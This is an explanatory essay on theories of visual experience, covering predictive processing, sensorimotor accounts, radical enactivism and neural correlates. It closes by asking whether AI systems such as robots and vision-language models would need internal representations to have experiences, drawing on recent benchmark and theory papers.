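According to predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts sensory input and corrects itself when the predictions fail. The predictions come from a generative model, a representation of the scene that can generate the sensory input the scene would produce. Supporters have proposed that conscious experience reflects whichever prediction leaves the least error, as *Sensorimotor predictions shape reported conscious visual experience* explains.

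Victor Lamme, who coauthored the experiments with rectangles, developed recurrent processing theory, which holds that visual experience arises when later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones. Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed, is stricter. It holds that visual information becomes conscious only when the brain makes it available to many systems at once, such as those for speech, memory and planning.

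The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin defend radical enactivism, which holds that basic seeing involves no representations. They accept that the brain has internal states and that experience changes them, but deny that these states describe anything.

| Theory | What the brain must contain | What would hurt the theory most |
|---|---|---|
| Fixations joined into a picture | A lasting, detailed model of the scene | Failure to combine successive fixations |
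| Marr's theory | A description of the surfaces in view, detailed mainly at the centre of gaze | Signs that the brain forms no such description, even within one fixation |
| Predictive processing | A model that is detailed enough to predict the input | Perception that expectations do not affect |
| Recurrent processing theory | Activity in visual areas, possibly detailed but brief | Sparse experience despite detailed feedback between these areas |
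| Global workspace theory | A small amount of widely available information | Experience of things that never reach the workspace |
| Radical enactivism | Internal states that describe nothing | Basic seeing that depends on states that can be right or wrong |

Only the theory in the top row has strong direct evidence against it, from the experiments with dots and grey bars. Missed changes are little evidence against recurrent processing theory, since a viewer may experience the airliner's engine vividly but fail to retain it when the picture changes. Missed changes fit global workspace theory well, but overflow would be a serious problem for it.

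Change blindness seems to pose a problem for predictive processing. If a viewer's brain predicts an aeroplane's engine and the engine has gone, the resulting error should alert her. Supporters offer two explanations for why it might not. Her brain may predict only something vague, such as more aeroplane, which both pictures satisfy. Or it may register the error but give it little weight. The weight depends on the signal's precision, the inverse of its variance, which measures how reliable the brain takes the signal to be. Many supporters think that attending to something raises the precision of signals from it, so a viewer studying the tail would barely respond to an error from the engine. Both explanations are reasonable, but because the theory can use either one, change blindness is only weak evidence for or against it.

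### Mastery as a predictive model

O'Regan and Noë held that perceiving requires mastery of sensorimotor contingencies, but they left open what this mastery consists of in the brain. The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2014) proposed in *A predictive processing theory of sensorimotor contingencies* that it is a predictive model of how sensory input would change under possible actions, including actions the person never performs.

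Suppose a woman in a garden notices something fluttering at the edge of her view. It could be a bird or a leaf. *Distinguishing volumetric content from perceptual presence within a predictive processing framework* points out that many models fit any given input, so the brain must also rely on how probable each one was beforehand. Bayes' theorem combines the two considerations:

P(bird | flutter) = P(flutter | bird) × P(bird) / P(flutter).

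In an invented example, the object is either a bird, with a prior probability of 0.4, or a leaf, with a prior probability of 0.6. A bird would flutter like this with probability 0.6 and a leaf with probability 0.2. Given the fluttering, the probability that the object is a bird is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.12), or two-thirds.

So far the model deals only with the input she already has. Seth's proposal adds predictions of the form P(input | cause, action), which describe what she would see if she took a given action. If she looked straight at a bird, she would see what looks like feathers with probability 0.9, and if she looked at a leaf, with probability 0.1. If she looks and does see what looks like feathers, the probability of a bird rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.033), or about 95 per cent. She would learn nothing about the flutter by looking at the garden gate, because she expects to see the same gate in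 either case. The model can therefore guide her eyes to where looking will help her tell a bird from a leaf. Seth adapts the garden example from Karl Friston and his colleagues, who treat saccades as tests of hypotheses. He does not give this calculation himself; Otworowska, Kwisthout and van Rooij (2014), in *Counter-factual mathematics of counterfactual predictive models*, note that he deliberately set the detailed mathematics aside.

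Seth uses these conditional predictions to explain why things seem real and present. A tomato seems to have a back because the viewer's brain predicts what she would see if she walked round it, even if she never does and feels no urge to. A painting of a pipe looks like a picture because it supports a much smaller range of predictions, since no movement will reveal the back of the pipe. Seth calls a model "counterfactually rich" if it covers a wide range of possible actions.

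Seth applies the same idea to synaesthesia, in which one sensation reliably triggers another. Some people see colours when they hear music but do not take the colours to be part of the world around them. Seth suggests that this is because the colours hardly respond to what the person does, staying the same when she moves or closes her eyes, so her brain has few contingencies between action and sensation to learn. Dreams fit this explanation less well, since a dreamt scene can seem real even if it remains visible when the dreamer dreams of closing her eyes.

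Seth's proposal keeps the idea of outside memory. The woman's model need not contain the bird's feathers or the veins of a leaf, only the expectation that she would see them if she looked. She gets the detail itself by looking at the garden. Seth uses "richness" to mean the range of actions a model covers, not how finely it depicts the scene. Someone looking at the airliner could therefore expect detail wherever she looks next and still have no record of the engine.

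But the proposal is no longer free of representations. The woman's predictions stand for a bird and for the results of looking, guide her eyes, and can be wrong. Seth also places the generative models wholly inside the brain. The garden shapes them over time, but it is not part of what makes up her experience at any moment. He therefore disagrees with claim (c), which denies that internal representations produce experience.

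Seth argues that the brain's use of probabilities could make the world look definite rather than hazy. A tomato may look solid and definite because the brain holds a large set of uncertain predictions about possible movements. If so, we can't reliably judge how definite the brain's representation of something is from how definite it looks. In a demonstration he describes, two pictures look the same to a person who stares at the centre, although one is badly distorted further out.

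Di Paolo (2014), in *The worldly constituents of perceptual presence*, objects that Seth hasn't separated what a person sees from how present it seems. An ellipse alone on a page looks like an ellipse, but inside a drawing of a cylinder it also looks like a circle seen at an angle. Seth attributes the difference to the richer predictions a viewer makes when looking at the cylinder. Yet the ellipse seems equally present on the page in both cases, so the richer predictions have changed what the person sees without changing how present it seems. Seth can accept that richer predictions affect both, but he then has to explain when they affect what a person sees and when they affect presence.

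Di Paolo also thinks that the world does more than correct the brain's predictions. Someone walking up a slope has a real tendency to go down it, whether or not she can detect it. He suggests that presence is sensitivity to such unrealised possibilities, which belong to the walker and the slope together. However, the slope can affect how things seem to her only if she is sensitive to it, and Seth can say that this sensitivity is in her brain. The example is better evidence that the possibilities exist in the world than that they are part of her experience.

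### Know-how without content

Hutto thinks O'Regan and Noë reintroduced representations well before Seth did. In *Knowing what?* (2005), he complains that they called perceptual knowledge practical but described it as knowledge that certain things would happen if the eyes moved. They also wrote of the brain judging, assuming and concluding. He proposes removing knowledge from the account altogether.

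Hutto argues that perceptual systems can behave in lawful ways without mastering any laws, just as a falling stone does, and that the laws are our descriptions of what these systems do. He thinks seeing is more like breathing than like tying shoelaces. A person can show someone else how to tie a lace, but not how to make an image slide across the retina.

He also argues that if experience consisted of expectations about what movement would reveal, a person whose expectations failed should stop seeing, but she is surprised and goes on seeing. This argument works against the claim that an experience is a set of correct expectations. It doesn't count against Seth's account, in which a failed prediction leads to a new one and the experience changes accordingly.

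According to Roberts's (2013) review of *Radicalizing Enactivism*, Hutto and Myin came to hold that only the most linguistically sophisticated perception and thought have representational content. A state, such as the belief that the kettle is on the stove, has content in this sense if it presents the world as being a certain way and so can be accurate or inaccurate. Hutto and Myin deny that basic seeing has such content.

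In *Perceptual presence enacted*, Myin, Zahidi and Degenaar apply this view to Seth's proposal. They agree that animals must be sensitive to the statistical patterns around them, but don't accept that this requires an inner model of those patterns. Planets follow Newton's laws without representing them. Similarly, an animal can be attuned to a tree without an inner model, because its past dealings with trees have prepared it to act appropriately.

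Hutto and Myin can accept the obvious objection that know-how must be stored somewhere, because a lasting change that guides behaviour is not necessarily a description. A person who has learned to see bottles differs from one who has not, even while she sleeps, so something in her brain must carry the difference. Similarly, years of walking wear a path across a field, and the path guides later walkers, but it is not a description of the people who made it.

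Their reply answers the objection if the objection is only about storage. It is less convincing when a stored state guides someone towards a particular thing she cannot see. A cook can turn accurately to a kettle that was out of view, but if someone has moved it, she will look in the wrong place. Myin and colleagues say that attunement can be "misaligned", as when an animal snaps at the reflection of a fly. They explain this by saying that the present situation doesn't unfold as past ones did, not that a model fails to match the world. But the cook's state is about this kettle and where it was a minute ago, and it is hard to see what is gained by calling that state misaligned instead of mistaken.

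Hutto and Myin could say that the cook is doing something more sophisticated than basic seeing, and Schlicht and Starzak (2019) observe that enactivists do not deny that sophisticated cognition has content. But the more everyday looking counts as sophisticated, the less their claim tells us about ordinary vision. *Not-Quite-So Radical Enactivism* (2016) raises a related difficulty. People interact with far more of the world than they are aware of, so something has to separate the conscious interactions from the rest, and representations seem the most likely candidate. Radical enactivists have to explain cases like the driver who adjusts to a red car without noticing its colour.

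Noë accepts neither view. In *The enactive approach* (2021), he argues that the world seems present because the perceiver knows the sensorimotor contingencies, not just because they hold. He holds that this knowledge is practical, available to animals without language, and a property of the whole animal rather than its brain. He also objects that on Hutto and Myin's view nothing would show up for such an animal at all. *Re-affirming experience, presence, and the world*, a reply on behalf of radical enactivism, rejects this objection. Noë may be right that knowledge belongs to a person rather than a part of her, but that doesn't answer Seth's question of what must be true of her brain for her to have it, and a predictive model is at least a definite answer.

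### What a neural correlate has to match

Researchers looking for neural correlates of consciousness often want to find the brain processes that determine what a person experiences, such as red instead of green, and not only those that keep her awake and aware. The philosopher David Chalmers calls these processes content correlates. Many researchers assume that the content of the correlate must match the content of the experience, so that an experience of a straight line cannot rest on a representation of a crooked one.

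If a bookcase seems detailed only because its titles are available at a glance, the matching requirement doesn't call for a brain state that matches the titles. Researchers should look instead for whatever lets the viewer know how to reach them, which Seth proposes is a set of conditional predictions. But if she experiences all the titles at once, some area of the brain must carry them all at once, which rules out any area with a small capacity.

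In *An embarrassment of richnesses*, the philosopher Benjamin Kozuch uses this reasoning against one version of the popular view that conscious vision depends on the prefrontal cortex, the area at the front of the brain that supports planning, reasoning and the control of attention. His target is what he calls the upper-deck theory, which holds that the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of visual experience, so that a person sees red because her prefrontal cortex represents red. He does not attack the lower-deck theory, which holds that the content sits in visual areas and becomes conscious only when it connects with prefrontal activity in the right way.

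Higher-order thought theory holds that a mental state is conscious when another, belief-like state represents it. Suppose a woman's visual areas represent green while the higher state represents her as seeing red. Kozuch reports that nearly all defenders of the theory say she would experience red. On this view, the higher state determines what she experiences. The prefrontal cortex is the most likely location for such states.

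If the upper-deck theory is true, the prefrontal cortex must at every moment represent everything that appears in visual experience. Kozuch relies on three descriptions of experience that he considers largely uncontroversial:

- People experience many colours, shapes and other simple properties in many parts of the visual field.
- They experience what is at the centre of gaze in fine detail, like the lines on the palm of a hand.
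- They experience some brightness or hue in every part of the field.

He then asks whether any prefrontal function could supply that much detail. Attention can track at most eight objects, and only if they are well spaced. The highest figure he cites for visual working memory is 24 items, for displays with an obvious pattern such as a row of circles of one colour. Metacognition, the ability to judge how reliable one's own perceptions are, seems no more likely to supply the detail, since the brain has little apparent reason to keep assessing its confidence in the brightness of every patch of sky.

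Kozuch adds that these functions probably use representations stored elsewhere. The main theories of visual working memory place its contents in the visual cortex or the parietal cortex, further back in the brain. Magnetic stimulation of a prefrontal area important for working memory did not seem to affect fragile memory, which has a larger capacity than working memory.

His most striking argument applies the idea of outside memory within the brain. He thinks the prefrontal cortex need not copy what visual areas already hold, just as the brain need not copy a scene it can look at again. It can let those areas serve as their "own best model". An argument against detailed models in general thus becomes an argument about where in the brain the detail is. But the argument rests only on efficiency, and brains do sometimes duplicate information.

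### Does change blindness remove the detail?

Change blindness seems to undermine Kozuch's starting point, since people who miss a vanishing engine may experience much less than he assumes. He replies by distinguishing sensory content, such as colour, shape and motion, from higher-level content, such as seeing something as a gorilla. A person who misses the gorilla may still experience a black moving shape. Someone who misses the engine's disappearance may experience grey metal and then an empty patch without representing the change.

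The experiments are consistent with this reading, but they do not support it over the alternative that she experienced neither the metal nor the empty patch in any detail. Kozuch claims only consistency. The reading also relies heavily on his three descriptions, which are weaker than they first appear. For example, when people failed to notice that most of a virtual scene had turned grey, his third description was compatible with whatever they experienced, because it requires only brightness or hue.

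The honeycomb pattern is harder to explain as a loss of high-level content, because the short lines people could not see away from the centre were simple shapes. Kozuch can accept this because he claims that we see fine detail only at the centre of gaze. But the palm he uses as an example is too large to fit that claim. At reading distance it is roughly 11 degrees wide, more than five times the width of the fovea, so some of its apparent detail probably comes from moving the eyes.

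Defenders of the upper-deck theory can question how much detail the prefrontal cortex has to represent. In one experiment, people were more likely to report a striped pattern that was not there when they were not attending to the place where it might appear. Some researchers take such results to mean that people overestimate how rich their peripheral experience is. If so, the prefrontal cortex might need to represent only a few details, together with a general judgement that the rest of the scene is detailed too. This answer particularly suits higher-order theorists, who hold that the higher state determines what experience is like. On their view, a higher state that represents a scene as full of detail fully explains why the scene seems detailed.

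Kozuch answers that people who report a false pattern may really experience one. Their experience would then be inaccurate but just as detailed, and the prefrontal cortex would still have to supply its content. It is also unclear how a general judgement could make one circle look larger than another. Such a judgement better explains why a person says her view is rich than why she seems to see particular things.

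He nevertheless calls his conclusion tentative, because closer study of change blindness and similar findings might show that experience contains much less than it seems to. Even if he is right about the upper-deck theory, the prefrontal cortex could still be necessary for consciousness in the lower-deck way. Global workspace theory can take that form if the workspace draws on content that stays in visual areas, but overflow would still be a problem for it.

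### What survives without a detailed model

Evidence against a detailed internal model does not count against every kind of internal model. People who cannot merge two patterns of dots across a saccade may still represent surfaces during each fixation, predict what the next glance will show, and hold a few items ready for use. Marr's theory, predictive processing and global workspace theory are all compatible with the absence of a lasting picture. So is Seth's version of the sensorimotor account, which needs a model of what looking would reveal, not a copy of the scene.

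Recurrent processing theory is compatible with change blindness for a different reason, since any detail it requires only has to last an instant. The experiments give radical enactivists limited support. Their view also needs evidence that people don't internally represent gist, layout or particular objects, and the experiments mostly suggest that people do.

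## Would an AI system need internal representations to have experiences?

In the 1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks began building robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that kept no lasting map of the rooms they moved through. In one of them, the lowest layer of control steered away from nearby obstacles, a second made the robot wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. The layers responded to fresh sensor readings, so if someone moved a chair overnight, the robot would not be relying on an outdated map. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model. He proposed that all intelligent behaviour could arise this way, without explicit representations of the world (Richens, Abel et al., 2025, *General agents contain world models*).

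Brooks's proposal was about behaviour, and a robot might behave well without experiencing anything. O'Regan and Noë cite his work as a use of ideas similar to their own, and they also give a condition that a machine would have to meet to be visually aware.

### Missiles and automatic pilots

O'Regan and Noë's main example is a guidance system that steers a missile towards an enemy plane. When the missile turns left, the plane's image moves right in its sights, and when the missile slows down, the image shrinks in a predictable way. A working system adjusts to these changes, so O'Regan and Noë say that it has mastery of the sensorimotor contingencies of tracking planes. If the system breaks down, its camera may still register the plane, but the system no longer uses the signal properly. A system may also have separate programs for different types of plane, and it exercises its mastery only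 for the type whose program is running.

O'Regan and Noë argue that to be visually aware, "a creature (or a machine for that matter)" must both have this mastery and use it for thought and planning. They compare the driver who does not notice the red of the car ahead to an automatic pilot. The missile presumably fails the second requirement. Neither requirement includes living tissue or a stored picture.

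The planning condition is too vague to settle hard cases. For example, a guidance system that compares two routes to its target is planning in a minimal sense. O'Regan and Noë could deny that comparing routes is planning, or they could call the system slightly aware, since they treat awareness as a matter of degree.

### A picture encoded once

Vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and produce text, are a more pressing case than missiles because they can hold a conversation about a scene. A typical one works as follows:

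1. The program divides a picture into small patches and turns them into a sequence of visual tokens, which are lists of numbers.
2. A language model processes these tokens along with any text, and keeps intermediate results for each token in a cache.
3. The model produces its answer piece by piece. At each step, an operation known as attention gives some of the cached results more weight than others, so the model can draw on the top left of the picture at one step and the middle at the next.

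The picture and the conversation so far make up the model's context. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such models as apparently passive perceivers because they encode the image once and have no explicit loop between perception and action. But it adds that shifting attention among the tokens might partly substitute for looking around.

One way to test whether a model's context is an outside memory or an internal record is to see whether the model still needs the picture after encoding it. *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models* (Frontera Del Valle, 2026) reports an experiment in which a small model had to name the colour of one of four squares. It was right 84.4 per cent of the time when the picture came with the question, and 85.0 per cent when it had encoded the picture earlier and the question came as text alone. Guessing would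 give 16.7 per cent. The similar scores are not very surprising, since the model uses encoded tokens in both cases, but they show that it needed nothing more from the picture.

By this test, the context is inside the system. If someone repaints a square after the model has encoded the picture, the model can't discover the new colour by shifting its attention, as it could with an outside memory. The context is separate from the trained weights, which hold what the model has learned in general, but a person's memory of the last few seconds is also separate from her general knowledge, and we still count it as inside her. The context can still be inside the system in the same way, rather than outside it like a page of notes on a desk.

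The context also covers the whole picture and does not fade in half a second, though the encoding may have lost some detail. A vision-language model of this kind keeps a broad record of the scene but cannot look again, which makes it almost the reverse of the human viewer that O'Regan and Noë describe.

### Systems that look again

Other AI systems can look again. A program that operates a computer takes a screenshot, encodes it, and chooses an action such as scrolling down. It then takes another screenshot and adds it to its context. The current screen is an outside memory for this program, because a new screenshot shows whatever has changed.

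A program that crops and enlarges part of a stored picture is an intermediate case. It can recover detail that the first encoding lost, so it consults something outside the model. But the stored picture doesn't change when the scene does, so the program can't use it to check how the scene looks now.

Tao and colleagues tested models on tasks that people solve by looking back and forth, such as following a tangled rope. Without running programs, the best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6 per cent of the 85 items, while three people averaged 96.1 per cent. Some models could also write and run their own programs to analyse the pictures, and these models solved between 24.7 and 50.6 per cent. Being able to inspect a picture again therefore seems to help, but the models still scored far below people. On realistic pictures, they often failed to detect errors in their own analysis.

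Looking again also requires knowing where to look. Xie, Li and Meng (2026), in *Is It Still There?*, studied the problem a robot faces when it returns to a room and has to work out which objects have moved. They gave vision-language models frames from two videos of the same place and asked what had changed. As a check, they split single videos in two, so that nothing had changed between the parts. The models still reported changes in 83 to 93 per cent of these cases, often because an object was in view in only one part.

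One of these models, Qwen3.5, raised false alarms in 93 per cent of cases when the two halves of a video showed different parts of a room. Xie and colleagues then used a separate program to reconstruct the room in three dimensions and find where each object ought to be. When they asked the same model whether the object was still at that spot, its false alarms fell to 12 per cent, so its errors had come mostly from failing to work out where the object should be.

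This is a problem for the strongest reading of Brooks's slogan. A robot can use a room as its record of where the chair is now, but to notice that the chair has moved, it needs at least a rough record of where the chair was. The reconstruction locates the chair's earlier position using walls, tabletops and other things that stay put. This resembles the layout that Rensink thinks people keep from one glance to the next.

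### Information that a system encodes but does not use

A system may also contain the right information and not use it. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, showed small models pairs of pictures that differed in one countable feature, for example an ordinary ostrich and one edited to have three legs. The smallest model counted correctly in 138 of 197 ordinary pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. It usually gave the familiar number for both pictures in a pair.

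The researchers then trained separate networks, called probes, to read the number from the model's internal states at each stage of processing. In about half of the cases where the model had answered with the familiar number, a probe at an intermediate stage gave the true number a probability above 50 per cent. The researchers also inserted internal states from the processing of the edited picture into the processing of the ordinary one. Late states shifted the model towards the edited number, but early ones had little effect.

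The result resembles the human experiments in which people missed a change but could still pick out the old object and the new one. It is doubtful, though, whether the intermediate states represent three legs, because a probe can find information in a state even if that state never guides what the system does. Anyone who thinks that experience requires representation has to decide whether information that only a probe can use counts as representation.

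A model can also neglect a picture in favour of text. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) added false descriptions to questions about pictures. On questions about everyday pictures, Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 85.5 to 50.8 per cent, while a version of Claude Sonnet stayed at about 67 per cent. These are older models, but the results show that a system with a picture in its context will not necessarily base its answer on the picture.

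Zhang, Liu and colleagues' *DiffSpot* (2026) tested whether 13 models could find differences between pairs of web page screenshots that differed in one property, such as the size of some text. The best model found 40.7 per cent of the differences. Some models were also cautious about reporting differences. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 each found about 31 per cent, and reported a difference in only 0.4 per cent of identical pairs.

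This is closer to a spot-the-difference puzzle than to change blindness, because the models received both screenshots together. There seems to be no published study of current models on the flicker task, and it is unclear what one would show, because a model that receives separate still pictures has no visual transient for a blank screen to hide.

Inattentional blindness is easier to imitate. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) adapts the method in which something unexpected appears while a person does a counting task, and describes models that leave out hazards they could otherwise report. As with people, a missing report is weak evidence about what the system encoded. It is even weaker evidence about what a model experienced, because nobody knows whether models experience anything.

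### What a capable agent must contain

Brooks's claim that intelligent behaviour needs no model of the world now faces a mathematical objection from Richens and colleagues. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term "world model" for video generators and simulators, among other things. Richens and colleagues use it narrowly, to mean an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another.

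They make three main assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, its probabilities stay fixed, and every state is reachable from every other.
- The agent observes the full state of the environment at every step, and its choices involve no randomness.
- The agent can pursue any goal that combines up to n subgoals in sequence. Its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible, so a small δ means a very competent agent.

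They then prove that anyone who can watch how the agent acts on different goals can work out a world model from its choices. If P is the true probability that an action has a certain result and P̂ is the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof depends on giving the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a cup with probability 0.8 on each attempt. The robot must try ten times, and its first move commits it to either at most k successes or more than k. An ideal robot chooses "more than 7", which has a 68 per cent chance, but chooses "at most 8" over "more than 8", which has a 38 per cent chance. An observer who sees the robot's choice change between k = 7 and k = 8 can infer that the probability of picking up the cup is between about 0.74 and 0.84, and more attempts would narrow that range.

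The formula puts no useful limit on the error for rare events. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error for an event of probability 0.8 is at most about 0.06. For an event of probability 0.01, the limit is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may have learned nothing about that event. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited skill or short horizons need only a fairly sparse model of the more common events.

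They also prove that the result does not extend to short-sighted agents, which pursue only goals that their next action must achieve. Such an agent has to pick the action most likely to work, but it does not need to know how likely that is. A robot that just steers away from whatever is in front of it may be close to this case. The theorem therefore counts against Brooks's broader claim about all intelligent behaviour, but not against his simplest robots.

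*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments that the agent can only partly observe. The proof for agents that choose partly at random requires δ to be below one half.

The theorem is compatible with outside memory. In the original version, the agent observes the whole environment at every step, so it never has to remember what the scene contains, but it must have learned what its actions would do. An agent could keep no record of a room's details and still satisfy the theorem, much like a viewer on Seth's account, who predicts what looking would reveal. In a partly observable environment, the agent may have to remember some things that are out of view, but perhaps only those that affect its goals.

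Real systems do leave out information they don't need. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) trained a robot-control system with a visual tag that identified the task in every training frame. The system never learned to use the tag, because its verbal instructions already identified the task.

The theorem also does not imply that a capable agent is conscious. It applies to any sufficiently competent agent, however it works inside, and the proof does not involve experience. A weather forecasting program contains a far more elaborate predictive model than a mouse does, yet few people think the program is conscious. Radical enactivists can even deny that the agent represents anything, just as they deny that planets represent anything when they follow Newton's laws. This reply is weaker if the agent learned how to act from what happened to it, because the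 information then got into the agent somehow. But the theorem alone does not show what form that information takes in the agent.

### What the answer depends on

Whether an AI system would need internal representations depends on what experience requires.

**If experience requires representation**, an AI system would need internal representations to have experiences, but it is difficult to say what they must do. Vision-language models already have internal states that carry information about a picture and guide their answers. On global workspace theory, if a model internally counted three legs in a picture but the count never affected its answer, the count would not be conscious, because it is not widely available. Higher-order theory and predictive processing also require more than a stored picture. Higher-order theory requires a further state about the first one, and predictive processing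 requires continual prediction.

Recurrent processing theory comes closest to implying that a stored picture is enough for experience, because it requires neither report nor planning. But it does require feedback, which seems to be missing from the usual design of a vision-language model, where the cached results for a picture stay fixed while the model produces its answer. Even the view that experience arises when a detailed internal model becomes active requires the activity as well as the model, since if the model alone were enough, a phone with a photograph in its memory would be having a visual experience.

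**If experience requires skilled exploration**, the system doesn't need an internal picture of the scene, and having one would not be enough. It does need some internal basis for its mastery of how sensory input changes with movement, and O'Regan and Noë accept that the brain represents these laws of sensorimotor contingency. A program that operates a computer has some of the right abilities. It can learn that scrolling moves the page and zooming enlarges it, and use this in its plans. But it has nothing like a visual transient to alert it to changes, and it will miss a message that appears and vanishes between two screenshots. It is also unclear how much practical mastery such programs have. A model that can explain why a coin looks narrower when it turns may still be unable to use that knowledge when it controls a camera.

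Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues turned part of this idea into a property researchers can look for in AI systems. Their report *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) derives 14 indicators from scientific theories of consciousness, on the working assumption that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. A system with more of the indicators is a better candidate for consciousness. One indicator is that the system models how its outputs affect its inputs and uses this model in perception or control. Butlin and Long defended the same general method with a larger group in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025).

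O'Regan and Noë give an example of how a system could acquire such a model. In it, engineers are steering an underwater vessel by remote control when a sea monster mixes up the cables. They can regain control by pressing each lever and watching which dials and screens change. A robot could do the same with its motors and cameras.

This indicator, a model of how an agent's outputs affect its inputs, comes from theories that stress the body and action. But such a model is a kind of representation, so radical enactivists would not accept it as a requirement. The indicator may also be too easy to meet. When an agent observes its whole environment, a model of how its actions affect the environment is also a model of how its outputs affect its inputs. By Richens and colleagues' theorem, any sufficiently capable agent in such an environment contains the information for this model. We would then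 learn little from the indicator about which capable agents are conscious. A stricter version could require the agent to separate the effects of its own movements from changes in the world, an ability the theorem does not guarantee. People do this when they turn their heads and the room seems to stay still.

If experience requires only contentless interaction, as radical enactivists hold for basic seeing, an AI system could have experiences without internal representations. Lacking a map would not rule out experience in Brooks's robots, but they would not automatically have it, because radical enactivists still need to explain which interactions involve experience. A stored picture would matter only if it changed how the system interacted with its surroundings.

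If experience requires life, a system that isn't alive cannot have experiences, whatever representations it has. Seth's predictive account might suggest that machines could be conscious, but he has since argued that consciousness may depend on being a living creature. Supporters of this kind of view point out that an animal has to keep itself alive, so things can go well or badly for it. Nothing can go well or badly for the missile in this way. O'Regan and Noë say that what counts as mastery depends on a system's purpose, and that the same guidance system might need to lunge about frighteningly in a fairground ride. People choose the system's purpose in both the missile and the ride.

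Even if a program had all 14 of Butlin and Long's indicators, a supporter of the life view would not be convinced that it had experiences, because she rejects the assumption that computation is enough. But if engineers built something that was alive, we would still have to ask whether it needed internal representations to have experiences. Bacteria are alive, and anyone who doubts that they have experiences has to say what is needed besides life.
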